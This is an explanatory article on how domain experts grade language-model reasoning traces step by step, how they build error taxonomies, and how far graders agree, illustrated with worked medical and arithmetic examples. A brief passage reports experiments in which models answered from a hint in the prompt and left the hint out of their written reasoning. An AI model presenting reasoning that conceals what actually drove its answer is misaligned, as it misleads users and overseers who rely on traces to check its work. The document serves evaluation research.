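# Expert review of model reasoning traces and the error taxonomies built from it

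## What is a reasoning trace, and why grade more than the answer?

Expert review of reasoning traces is a way to evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a model answers a question in medicine, physics, chemistry or law, it usually writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, as well as its conclusion. Domain experts, such as physicians for medical questions, grade the parts of the trace and the final answer separately and note each error they find. Researchers then sort the errors into an error taxonomy, a set of categories with rules for what belongs in each.

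Most testing of language models looks only at the final answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers recorded as correct. A program puts the questions to the model, compares each final answer with the reference answer and reports the share that match, called answer accuracy. This takes little time or money, particularly when answers are short. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems, every answer is a whole number, so the program only has to match digits. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe that developers' announcements and technical reports usually give answer accuracy for much harder benchmarks too, even those presented as measuring "graduate-level reasoning".

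A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its answer. Models write it mainly because it improves their answers, but it also gives other people a text they can check. Writing out steps helps because each pass through a language model's network produces one token (a word or part of a word) and performs a limited amount of computation, while many problems need more sequential steps than one pass allows. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, and the next pass can build on it. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in an idealised setting, a transformer (the standard design for language models) allowed to write *t*(*n*) steps on an input of length *n* can simulate any computation of *t*(*n*) steps on a Turing machine, the textbook model of a general computer.

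### Three texts that go by the same name

Researchers use the word "trace" for texts with quite different origins, and it matters which one a reviewer has in hand.

A reasoning trace is often a step-by-step solution that the model was asked to write. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave three models physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, and asked each for numbered steps with the final answer in a box. The numbering lets a grader identify, for example, step 6 as the place where the argument fails. Any model can supply such a solution. But many current models reason before they respond, and the solution they then write may omit dead ends from that earlier reasoning.

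Some developers also provide the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek's models return it in a separate field beside the final answer, according to *Thinking Mode*, part of the Chinese company's developer documentation. This text tends to be long and untidy. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), describes reasoning models that check their own work and backtrack, so a trace may contain a wrong step and, later, its correction. A single score for the whole trace cannot show whether the model corrected an error.

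Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known American developers, return at most a summary of a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, describes the visible text as a summary written by a different model. No setting returns the raw reasoning, and on many Claude models even the summary is off by default. OpenAI supplies a summary only on request. If a step is missing from a summary, a grader cannot tell whether the reasoning model skipped it or the summarizing model cut it. Studies that need the raw reasoning therefore tend to use open models, as *TRACE* (2026) did to test a score for how well a trace is constructed as an argument.

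The requested solution is the most practical of these texts for expert review because every model produces it in the same form, already divided into parts. But a taxonomy built from tidy solutions may not apply to raw reasoning, where false starts are common. Whichever text the experts read, they are grading a written argument, which may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models answered from a hint in the prompt and left the hint out of their working.

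### Right answers, wrong answers and the working behind them

A simple arithmetic problem shows how a trace and its answer can differ in correctness. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both, is 21. The table gives four invented responses to the problem of finding it.

| Final answer | Trace | Example | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147; 462 = 3 × 147 + 21; 147 = 7 × 21; so the answer is 21 | Success |
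| Right | Flawed | 1071 = 21 × 51 and 462 = 21 × 22; 51 is prime, so 51 and 22 share no factor; so the answer is 21 | Success |
| Wrong | Flawed | The first remainder appears as 137 instead of 147; every later division is correct; so the answer is 1 | Failure |
| Marked wrong | Sound | The working and the answer are those of the first row, but the reference answer is a misprinted 12 | Failure |

Answer accuracy keeps the right answers apart from the wrong ones and runs together everything else.

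Grading only the answer does not distinguish a proof from a lucky guess when both are correct. In the second row, 51 is not prime (it is 3 × 17), but it shares no prime factor with 22, and one more line would fix the argument. Other right answers have much weaker support. Yeadon and colleagues mention memorised items, guesses, and errors that cancel out. Memorisation is a particular worry with public benchmarks, because the model's training text may have included the test questions or near copies of them. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question on the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has met the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can answer it by recall, and someone who has never met the phrase could hardly work it out. A right answer to that question is evidence of knowledge, but only weak evidence of reasoning.

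Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that models with similar answer scores can differ in how often their reasoning is wrong. They trained some models only on whether the final answer to a GSM8K problem was right, and others to imitate worked solutions written by people. The two approaches produced almost the same share of wrong final answers, 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. The models trained on answers alone tended to reach right answers through wrong steps more often, although the human raters' estimates were noisy. The team reported the two kinds of error separately because anyone with the reference answers can automatically discard traces with wrong final answers, but can't use this check to catch wrong steps that lead to a right answer.

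Answers marked wrong also have different causes. A model that miscopies one remainder and a model that doesn't know how to find a common divisor both score zero on the question, but they need different remedies. The last row of the table covers sound traces whose answers are marked wrong. If the final answer is the one the trace derives, it must be right, and the test is at fault. Either the question or its reference answer is defective (a benchmark error), or the scoring program has rejected a correct answer, perhaps because it was written in another form (a scoring error). If the model instead derives 21 but puts 12 in the box, the error is the model's. Without reading the trace, a researcher would record all of these as failures of reasoning.

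### Why the grader has to know the subject

Any patient reader can check the sum above, but spotting an error on a specialist question may require knowledge of the field. Users who ask specialist questions also often want the explanation as well as the answer.

Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, asked models to predict the outcome of real court cases from the facts. In one Korean case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued the insurer for payment after a death, and the court dismissed the claim. The policy covered only accidents that were sudden, fortuitous and external. OpenAI's model o3 wrongly gave choking as the cause of death, based on a paramedic's report among the facts. A lay reader might well accept that step as a plausible reading of the evidence. A lawyer would see that the outcome depends on it, because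 choking counts as an external event and the effect of an existing medical condition does not.

Suppose two traces both correctly predict that the court will dismiss the claim, but one works through the conditions of the policy and the other ignores them. Both get the same score for answer accuracy, but Lee and colleagues argue that a legal expert would find the first far more useful. Their ten-point scoring scheme reflects this by giving five points for the correct final order, two for raising the issues that the court dealt with, and three for resolving those issues correctly. When licensed lawyers and a model grader applied the scheme to the same traces, the lawyers were stricter. The model grader more readily accepted a legal concept that resembled the right one but was different.

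Checking a legal or medical trace also requires knowledge of statutes, precedents, drug interactions or guidelines that don't appear in the question and may have changed since last year, whereas a maths problem generally contains everything needed to check its solution. Lee and Hockenmaier found that existing collections of graded traces mostly cover self-contained problems and simple factual questions, and they name medicine and law among the fields that need new ones. A well-structured argument can still rest on a false fact, and a reviewer has to know the subject to catch it. The results of *TRACE* suggest that structure is therefore a weaker guide to correctness in these fields. Its score for the structure of an argument separated right from wrong answers in all six groups of subjects, but the gap was smaller where questions depended on retrieving knowledge than where they depended on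 deduction.

Lee and colleagues argue that errors in a trace can do harm in law and medicine if users rely on the response for important decisions, even when the final answer is correct. A physician who gets the right dose with a wrong explanation may apply that explanation to the next patient. Uesato and colleagues make the same case for education, where students need the steps at least as much as the answer. Neither team measured how often people act on faulty explanations, so their work gives a reason to examine traces but no estimate of the harm.

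### What counts as a good step

To grade a trace in parts, reviewers need a unit to grade and criteria to grade it by. The unit is normally the step, which is one numbered or otherwise separated part of the trace. The criteria have differed a good deal between studies, and Lee and Hockenmaier grouped them under four headings.

*Factuality* concerns whether a step is true. The step must agree with the material in the question and with facts the question takes for granted. For example, if a supplied document dates Einstein's birth to 1879, a step that puts it in 1789 fails. Simple facts are easy to look up, but the survey describes subtler background knowledge as an open problem for automatic checking, and domain experts have the most to contribute there.

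A step is *valid* if it follows from the earlier steps. This usually means that the earlier steps entail it, or at least do not contradict it, in factual reasoning, and that the calculation is correct in mathematics.

A step is *coherent* if everything it relies on has already appeared in the trace. A step that adds 42 to 16 without showing where the 42 came from is incoherent, even if 42 is the right number. People disagree about coherence more than about the other criteria because they differ over which small steps a writer may leave out.

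*Utility* is whether the step helps to reach the correct final answer. In the game of making 24 from four given numbers, 5 + 7 = 12 is a useful first step if the other two numbers are 6 and 4, because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Researchers can estimate utility without a human grader by letting the model continue from the step many times and counting how often it reaches the reference answer.

That last method takes little effort, but it cannot reliably replace judgements of validity, although developers of automatic graders hoped for a while that it could. In the second row of the table, the step "51 is prime" is false but leads straight to the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier report that such steps are the main reason validity and utility diverge, and that graders which combine the two do better than graders which use either alone. Because a test of utility judges a step by the final answer,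 it can miss the same errors that expert review is supposed to catch. Experts can judge truth and validity independently of the answer.

### Origins and order of work

The method combines two older practices, labelling steps and building categories. Step labelling comes from mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model solutions to word problems. A far larger set of step labels, PRM800K, followed. Category building comes from qualitative research in the social sciences, where researchers describe interviews or documents in their own words before any categories exist (open coding), then group the descriptions.

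The choice of traces limits what a review can find. For *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), researchers collected 601 traces with wrong final answers and read thirty of them closely to settle on six error types. Two people then sorted the traces with a shared rubric, resolving hard cases by agreement. Nearly 94% of the traces fitted at least one type. But a sample made up only of wrong answers cannot include bad reasoning behind right ones, so anyone looking for such reasoning has to sample traces with correct answers too.

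Experts grade the steps in each trace separately from the final answer. Researchers then remove or correct faulty questions so that a bad reference answer is not counted as a model's mistake. They group the remaining errors into categories before counting how often each category occurs.

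## How do experts grade the parts of a trace?

Reviewers can grade every step of a trace, mark only the first false step, grade components such as recalled knowledge and arithmetic, or judge the trace as a whole. The same trace can score well under one scheme and badly under another.

A model has to say whether a patient's creatinine clearance is above 50 millilitres per minute. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, and doctors use its clearance to estimate how well the kidneys work. The patient is a 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre. A common formula for men estimates the clearance as

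(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine).

The right value is therefore 80 × 72 / 72 = 80. The model's trace has five steps:

1. The clearance is (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine).
2. The age is 60, the weight is 72 and the creatinine is 1.0.
3. 140 − 60 = 90.
4. 90 × 72 / (72 × 1.0) = 90, so the clearance is 90.
5. 90 is more than 50, so the clearance is above the threshold.

The final answer is right, since 80 is also above 50, but step 3 is false.

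### Every step

A grader who marks every step has to decide how to grade step 4 of the creatinine trace, which calculates correctly from a wrong number and so reaches a false result. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of reasoning errors on puzzles, has separate labels for new errors, inherited errors and correct conclusions reached by luck. Its three annotators divided each step into a premise and a conclusion before choosing a label. The table applies those labels to the creatinine trace.

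| Step | True? | Follows from what came before? | *PHANTOM RECALL* label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formula | Yes | Recalled, not inferred | Logically sound |
| 2. Patient's values | Yes | Yes, from the question | Logically sound |
| 3. 140 − 60 = 90 | No | No | Deductive failure |
| 4. Clearance is 90 | No | Yes | Compounded failure |
| 5. Clearance is above 50 | Yes | Yes | Fortuitous correctness |

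If a trace makes a subtraction error and a later step uses the wrong number, graders who count false steps will find two errors, while those who count faulty inferences will find one. The gap can be much wider in a long trace, because later results that use the wrong number will usually be false as well. Unless graders label these inherited errors, the same subtraction error will appear in the taxonomy many times.

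Clinical reasoning can also go wrong by leaving something out, and a grader who checks only whether each statement is true may miss the omission. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), annotators of clinical cases could mark a segment correct only if it didn't leave out an important qualification that would change its interpretation. They could also answer "uncertain".

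Grading every sentence takes a lot of expert time. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five sets of expert-checked solutions, one of which has a grade for every sentence. That set has 452 arguments, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Six licensed US attorneys, two doctors and two experienced Lojban speakers checked 4,843 sentences. Two or three of them read each sentence, for a total of more than 10,000 judgements. In the surgery arguments, both doctors found a problem in 598 of 2,383 sentences, and only one of them did in another 479, about a fifth of the total. The team labelled those 479 sentences ambiguous and left them out when it tested models.

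One of the Lojban arguments resembles the creatinine trace. It reaches the right answer, and seven of its nine sentences passed both reviewers, but it divides the Lojban sentence into the wrong parts. Both reviewers also faulted its claim that Lojban puts the subject first, then the predicate, then the object. One of them called the claim "not necessarily false" but objected that it implied no other order was possible. Reviewers could fail a sentence for being misleading as well as for being untrue, which leaves more to their judgement.

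### The first false step

Marking only the first false step avoids the problem of inherited errors. In the creatinine trace, the expert marks step 3 and doesn't need to grade steps 4 and 5. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists mark the earliest step that commits to a false claim, even if another step contributed more to the final answer.

This saves work only on flawed traces, because a grader must still read a sound trace to the end before declaring it free of errors. The record leaves out everything after the marked error, so the grade would be the same if step 5 had compared the clearance with the wrong threshold. The record also doesn't show whether the marked error mattered, and in the creatinine trace it didn't.

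Some studies look for the earliest error that mattered. Two of them concern coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs to complete a task. In *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators with three years of software development experience marked the earliest decisive step, and a third expert resolved their disagreements. Their guideline counts a step as an error only when the agent commits to a flawed direction, so considering a wrong hypothesis among several is not an error. The same rule would suit the raw reasoning of other models, in which false starts are common.

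In *CodeTracer* (2026), the authors started from the failing test at the end of a run, found the step that produced the failure, and then traced back through what had led to that step. They stopped when the preceding steps contained no error or when the cause lay outside the agent's decisions. Two people independently graded a random 15% of the runs, and their choices of step had a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

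Graders can work backwards only from a failure. The creatinine trace gave the right answer, so nobody using this method would have examined it. If the question had asked for the clearance itself, a grader would have traced the wrong value of 90 back through step 4 to step 3.

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to predict what 427 Python programs would do when run, with twelve inputs for each program. The models produced 20,496 responses and were right at least 85% of the time on every type of input. Three of the authors then independently examined the failures. For each one, they marked the program statement where the trace first departed from the real execution and gave a reason why the trace as a whole failed.

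In one trace, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8, which made later terms that depended on this result wrong too. The failure's location is that calculation, and the reason is an arithmetic error. In another trace, Gemini reasoned correctly until the last line, where it reported the string it had built, "aaayyyaba", as "aaayyyaab". Basic statements, such as assignments and arithmetic, were the starting point of 746 failures, about half of those on valid inputs.

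The three graders were software-engineering researchers with the knowledge the task required, but they were grading for their own paper. Three more authors reviewed the labels and settled disagreements by consensus. The paper doesn't report how often the first three disagreed before that discussion. Unlike experts in most fields, the graders could check each step against a correct record, because a computer can run a Python program and show its state after every statement. A physician has no such record of how to reason about a patient.

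### Components

Grading by component shows which part of the work went wrong. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) divides a medical calculation into the choice of formula, the extraction of values from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final answer. A response counts as correct only if all four are correct. The creatinine trace has the right formula, values and final answer, but its arithmetic is wrong, so the response counts as incorrect.

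*From Scores to Steps* also defines a score for each part that uses only the traces in which every earlier part was right, so that an early error does not lower the score of every later part. If 80 of 100 traces have the right formula, and 60 of those 80 also have the right values, then value extraction scores 75%.

Whether an arithmetic error affects the final answer depends on the form of the question. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of medical calculations, describes extraction, formula recall and arithmetic as a sequence in which any failure leads to a wrong final answer. But the benchmark accepts values within 5% of the reference answer, so if that answer is 80, an arithmetic error that produces 83 still passes. An error that produces 90 fails, but it would not change the answer to a question that asks only whether the value is above 50.

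Researchers have to choose the components in advance, so the method works best when every question calls for the same kinds of work, as with medical calculations and questions about medical images. Physicians have graded GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, on image questions, scoring perception, recalled knowledge and inference separately. Even with such questions, a grader can't always tell which component failed. If the model had misread the man's age as 50, it would also have got 90, because 140 − 50 = 90. The grader can tell that the fault was in the arithmetic only because step 3 writes out the subtraction. If the trace had gone straight from the formula to 90, the grader would have had to guess.

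### The trace as a whole

Scores for a whole trace take the least work to collect and analyse, but they do not show where an error occurred. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), licensed experts scored explanations from 0 to 2 on five dimensions, including medical correctness and reasoning structure. The creatinine trace is orderly, so it would score well on structure. For medical correctness, one expert might give it 1, for "partially correct", because of its slip, while another might give it 2 because the clinical conclusion is right.

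Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, had five domain experts rate whole traces from ether0, a model that the research organisation FutureHouse built to design and modify molecules. Three of the experts had doctorates in organic chemistry, one had a doctorate in chemical engineering, and one was a doctoral candidate in organic chemistry. Each rated 15 traces and was paid $10 a trace. They used a five-point scale to show how far they agreed that the trace contained no contrived or performative reasoning (*genuineness*), that the answer came from the reasoning without sudden leaps (*faithfulness*), and that the trace showed non-linear reasoning, self-reflection or backtracking (*exploration*).

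The team concluded that ether0's reasoning was generally coherent and proceeded logically from question to answer. But none of the three statements addressed whether the chemistry was correct, so the ratings made little use of the experts' knowledge of chemistry. The creatinine trace would probably score well on genuineness and faithfulness despite its false subtraction. It would score badly on exploration because it goes straight to the answer, although a routine calculation doesn't need exploration. Genuineness is also hard to judge from the text, since a model can leave out whatever actually determined its answer.

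Written criticism preserves more detail than a set of scores. In the medical part of their collection, Recchia and colleagues gave doctors 319 multiple-choice questions with GPT-4's long answers. The same international medical resident reviewed every question, along with one doctor from a pool of nine, mostly British general practitioners. Each doctor chose an answer and explained any flaws in the model's argument. If they thought the model had chosen wrongly, they criticised both its argument for the option it chose and its argument against the right one. The doctors took a median of 29 minutes per question. At that rate, the 638 reviews would have taken about 300 hours.

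One question asked which clotting factor comes first in the pathway targeted by the drug a woman was taking to prevent blood clots. GPT-4 listed the common drugs and chose factor X. A doctor pointed out that the model had ignored her laboratory results. Her prothrombin time was raised and another clotting test was normal, which indicated a pathway that begins with factor VII. A low score for medical correctness would have shown that the answer was wrong, but not that the model had overlooked the test results it needed to find the right one.

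Another kind of whole-trace test checks only whether the reasoning supports the conclusion. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from each trace. Annotators read the question and the rest of the trace, then inferred the answer by choosing one of the original options or "inconclusive". They also judged whether the reasoning was coherent and whether it contained enough information to answer the question. The questions covered history, politics and global facts in six languages, and a translation model turned the non-English traces into English.

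The main human study produced 72 annotations. Pairs of annotators agreed on the inferred answer 80% of the time (kappa 0.7), on whether the information was sufficient 79% of the time (kappa 0.53), and on coherence 69.7% of the time (kappa 0.39). The paper calls two annotators in a pilot study experts but gives no subject qualifications for them or for the others, so this was not a review by domain experts. Subject knowledge might even have been a handicap, because a historian could choose the right option from memory when the trace did not support it.

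The creatinine trace would also pass this test, because an annotator who read that the clearance was 90 would reach the model's conclusion that it was above 50. The method detects traces whose reasoning supports a different answer from the final one, but it does not detect false premises.

Ovalle and colleagues then had a model grader apply the same test to more than 66,000 traces. Depending on which model produced the traces, the reasoning failed to support the answer in 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean traces, compared with 0.9% to 3.1% of English ones. Translation errors could explain some of that gap, and the grader also made mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning rules out option A and supports option D, but the grader recorded A.

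### What graders know before they grade

A grader who has the reference answer can see whether the model's conclusion matches it and spend the time looking for the cause of a failure. But the grader may search hard for faults in the reasoning behind a wrong answer and judge the reasoning behind a right one more leniently. None of the four studies with ether0, the Python programs, the medical questions and the withheld conclusions had people grade the same traces with and without the reference answer, so they don't measure this effect.

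Some graders also have a reference solution. For *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), physicians wrote out the reasoning steps for each question, and a model grader checked whether a trace supported each of them. A list like this makes omissions easy to see, but a strict grader might mark down a valid shortcut. In the creatinine example, the weight and the constant in the formula are both 72, so they cancel, and a trace could correctly go straight to 140 − 60 = 80 without multiplying by the weight.

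Solving the problem first is one way to keep the model's argument from influencing the grader. Recchia and colleagues took a similar approach in the programming part of their collection. Two annotators with programming expertise first judged whether a piece of code worked and supplied test cases to support their verdict, then read a model's arguments for and against the code. They agreed on whether the code worked in 96.6% of cases. The doctors gave their own answers with access to GPT-4's response, and the two doctors on a question chose the same answer only 60.8% of the time. The difference between the tasks could easily explain that gap, since doctors can't test a diagnosis in an exam question the way programmers can test code.

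The medical questions also provide some evidence about what happens when graders know the model's record. The researchers had chosen questions so that GPT-4's answer matched the reference answer on only 20% of them. They did not tell the doctors this at first, but before the last 170 questions they warned the doctors that the model did "rather poorly" and got only 20% right.

| How often the doctors chose the same answer as... | First 149 questions, no warning | Last 170 questions, after the warning |
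|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (the resident) | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| The reference answer (the resident) | 45.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4 (the pool of nine) | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| The reference answer (the pool of nine) | 53.7% | 54.1% |

The resident's answers changed as expected if the warning had made this doctor more sceptical. But the other doctors' answers hardly changed, and the team did not assign the warning at random. The resident may have improved with practice, or the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones. The two changes in the resident's answers had p-values of 0.037 and 0.034, and neither would be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. Even if the warning caused the changes, it may not have improved the resident's medical judgement. A doctor torn between the model's choice and another option could match the reference answer more often by taking the other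 option. The result is a good reason to tell every grader the same thing about the model, but it does not show how much such information changes grades.

Even after the warning, both the resident and the other doctors agreed with GPT-4 on more than half of the questions. The model's argument may have persuaded them, or they may have found the same questions hard. Some of the reference answers may also have been wrong. The researchers could have measured how persuasive GPT-4's response was by having half of the doctors answer before seeing it.

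Hiding a model's name prevents graders from favouring a system they admire. In *MedGuideX* (2026), two practising physicians compared explanations from the paper's own model and GPT-5.0, shown without names and in random order. The physicians saw the true diagnosis, and both models had got all 30 cases right, so the comparison concerned only the reasoning. However, the paper explicitly favoured cases in which its own model had the better explanation, judged on the same four dimensions that the physicians would rate. Hiding the names cannot correct for that selection, so the paper limits its findings to the selected cases.

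Graders may also see too little of the trace. For *ARBOR* (2026), four language-technology researchers checked possible failures in long traces, reading each flagged step with only the steps around it. They could answer "undecided", and they confirmed 110 of the 176 flagged steps they decided on. They could not decide from the text on 11 steps about abandoned lines of reasoning, roughly an eighth of the sample for that category. Reading the rest of the trace might have settled some of these cases, but it would have taken much longer.

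Reading only the traces that end in wrong answers also saves time. Abdollahi and colleagues did this, assuming that a wrong output probably reflects faulty reasoning. That assumption is plausible, but this approach misses bad reasoning behind right answers, which can be common. In the programming part of Recchia and colleagues' collection, annotators identified problems in 323 of 648 arguments that had reached the right verdict on the code. This share can't be generalized to ordinary use, because in many cases the researchers had prompted the model to argue for a particular verdict.

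## How far do experts agree on where a trace goes wrong?

Experts nearly always agree on whether a final answer is right and usually agree on whether the trace contains an error. They agree much less often on which step is the first false one. Agreement on the kind of error varies widely between studies, partly because some studies settle much of that question before the experts start.

### Raw agreement and kappa

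Raw agreement is the share of cases that two graders label the same way. It can make graders look better than they are when one label is much more common than the other. If nearly all traces are sound, two graders who label nearly all of them sound will agree most of the time, even if neither has read the traces.

Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

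Chance agreement is how often the graders would match if each flagged errors at the same rate but picked the traces at random. A negative kappa means they matched less often than that.

Suppose two experts read the same 100 traces for errors. Both flag 5 of them, each flags 5 more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 85. They give the same verdict on 90 traces, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each expert flags 10 traces in 100, so by chance both would flag a given trace with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

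The table compares these experts with two others who also disagree on 10 traces but read a set in which half the traces have errors.

| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both find an error | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first expert does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second expert does | 5 | 5 |
| Neither does | 85 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

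Kappa compares the number of disagreements with the number that chance would produce. Ten disagreements in 100 traces is a good result when errors are common and chance would produce 50, but it looks poor when errors are rare and chance would produce only 18.

Some researchers consider this unfair to the graders and report other measures as well. PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at 0.5 for any yes-or-no label, gives 0.80 for both columns, and Gwet's AC1 gives 0.88 for the first. But the low kappa does reflect a real problem, because the experts agreed on only 5 of the 15 traces that at least one of them flagged. An error taxonomy is built from the flagged traces, so the 85 sound ones raise raw agreement without contributing to the taxonomy.

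Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when most answers are the same. For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, three experts in each branch of engineering decided whether to approve the problem templates. In electrical engineering their raw agreement was 90%, with a kappa of 0.365 and an AC1 of 0.926. In civil and industrial engineering they approved every template, which leaves kappa undefined because chance agreement is also 100%. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about patients with a blood cancer. On one level of question they agreed on 83.3% of answers for one group of patients (kappa 0.69) and 75.0% for another (kappa 0.34). The paper attributes the second group's low kappa to the fact that 72.5% of its answers were "False".

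The three people who graded puzzle-solving steps for *PHANTOM RECALL* agreed with one another 89% to 93% of the time. A raw percentage like this is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the steps were wrong.

### How physicists labelled 237 traces

Yeadon and colleagues measured agreement on several judgements about the same traces, from the final answer down to the exact step.

They started from 228 questions in Humanity's Last Exam on physics and related fields such as biophysics. They kept the 178 without images, then narrowed these to the 144 that required an exact answer, to make lucky guesses less likely. They read these by hand and removed questions that needed only recall or a single step, which left 99. They set nine aside for a pilot and dropped another 11 during labelling because the question was ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7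 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the remaining 79 questions once, producing 237 traces.

Graders marked the first step containing a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier work. A false step counted even if it was later corrected or never used. Missing derivations and plausible but unsupported claims did not count.

The graders' instructions included an example in which a problem states that a body falls from height R. Step 2 of the trace gives the height as 2R, and the trace uses 2R from then on. Step 7 contains a separate mistake about relative displacement that determines the numerical answer. The grader should mark step 2, where the first error occurs. The team chose this rule because deciding which error mattered most would have required a second judgement, which they expected to be less reliable.

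During the pilot, exploratory reasoning caused more disagreement than anything else, so the team settled on a separate rule for it. Proposing, testing and abandoning an approach is not an error if every assertion along the way is true. For example, a trace can include a correct application of conservation of energy that is later dropped. If an approach is rejected because of an algebra mistake, the error is marked at the step where the mistake occurs.

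For the pilot, the lead author graded nine traces as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently graded 18 other traces. They noted whether the final answer was correct, which step was the first false one, how coherent the trace was and what type of error it contained.

The main study had a human arm and a separate model arm. Physicists with relevant expertise labelled 174 of the 237 traces before resources ran out. In the model arm, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled every trace, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also produced labels independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing those labels and the whole debate. GPT-5.5 was partly judging its own work, because it had written a third of the traces.

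| Judgement | Pilot: agreement between pairs of annotators | Main study: agreement between physicists and models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 | 0.956 |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 0.859 | 0.793 |
| Which step is the first false one? | 0.434 | 0.514, where both named a step |
| The same, within one step | 0.643 | Not reported |

These are raw agreement figures, but the paper's other numbers allow a rough conversion to kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In the final set, 107 of the 237 traces contained an error. If the pilot annotators found errors at about that rate, chance agreement on whether a trace had one would be about 0.50, and their observed agreement of 0.859 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.7. For the exact step in the main study, the team put chance agreement at 15.1%, so the observed 51.4% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.43.

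Counting choices one step apart as agreement could account for much of the rise from 0.434 to 0.643, because it makes chance matches more likely. In a ten-step trace, two graders who picked steps at random would choose the same step 10% of the time and land within one step of each other 28% of the time. But some near misses are reasonable differences of opinion. The team found that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error, for example when one step implies a false claim and the next states it.

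There is little evidence about agreement between human graders. The physicists in the main study produced 204 annotations of 198 different traces, so at most six traces had a second human grader. The main study therefore compares people with models, and only the 18 pilot traces show how far people agree with each other.

The lead author combined the two arms and settled the disagreements without seeing whether a label came from a physicist or a model. This prevented favouritism but left the decisions to one person. Those decisions set the labels of 42 traces, including 16 of the 24 with a correct answer and flawed reasoning. The labels therefore depend most on one person's judgement for the traces whose flaws a check of final answers would miss.

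### What the abandoned fields mean for taxonomies

Yeadon and colleagues dropped the coherence and error-type fields after the pilot. Annotators had given the same coherence rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements. A rating that hardly varies does little to distinguish traces, even when graders agree on it.

Two of the error-type categories accounted for 74.5% of 98 judgements. That left about 25 judgements for all the others, too few to show whether graders could tell those categories apart. The pilot shows that graders may rarely use most of a plausible list of categories when they label real traces, and that a small trial can reveal this before anyone labels the full set. It doesn't rule out useful categories for physics errors.

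Disagreement about which step went wrong is a more general problem for taxonomies, because it can lead to disagreement about the category. In the training example, step 2 misreads the question and step 7 gets the mechanics wrong. Two experts might describe both mistakes the same way, but if one marks step 2 and the other marks step 7, they will count the trace under different categories. Researchers can reduce the problem by settling which step to label before asking experts for the category, or by recording every error in the trace.

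### Why some studies report high agreement on categories

Other studies report much better agreement on the kind of error, but they usually give the graders an easier task.

Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, had four models explain 60 articles of Vietnamese law in plain language, with a practical example. Each model did this twice, producing 480 explanations. Legal experts helped refine a list of nine error categories, such as leaving out an exception, misinterpreting a legal term, or drawing the wrong conclusion from an example. Two raters from a team of five law students independently labelled each explanation, with a kappa of 0.72, then resolved their differences in a group session. Le rightly calculated kappa before that session, because labels settled by discussion would match anyway.

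The students also rated the explanations for accuracy and discussed any large differences in those ratings. If they did that before labeling the errors, as the order of the study's phases suggests, some of the labels weren't fully independent. The task also differed from grading a trace, because the raters compared an explanation with an article of law and did not have to find the first false step in a derivation. And a single kappa for nine categories can hide a few that the raters confused.

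*EngTrace* is closer to expert review of traces. Fifteen engineers, three for each branch of engineering, graded 300 solutions step by step. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.966 on final answers and 0.781 on individual steps. The 0.781 isn't comparable with the 0.434 for physics traces, because the engineers labelled every step and didn't have to pick out a single one. They also graded solutions to textbook-style problems with a reference derivation, whereas Yeadon and colleagues used questions chosen to make current models fail.

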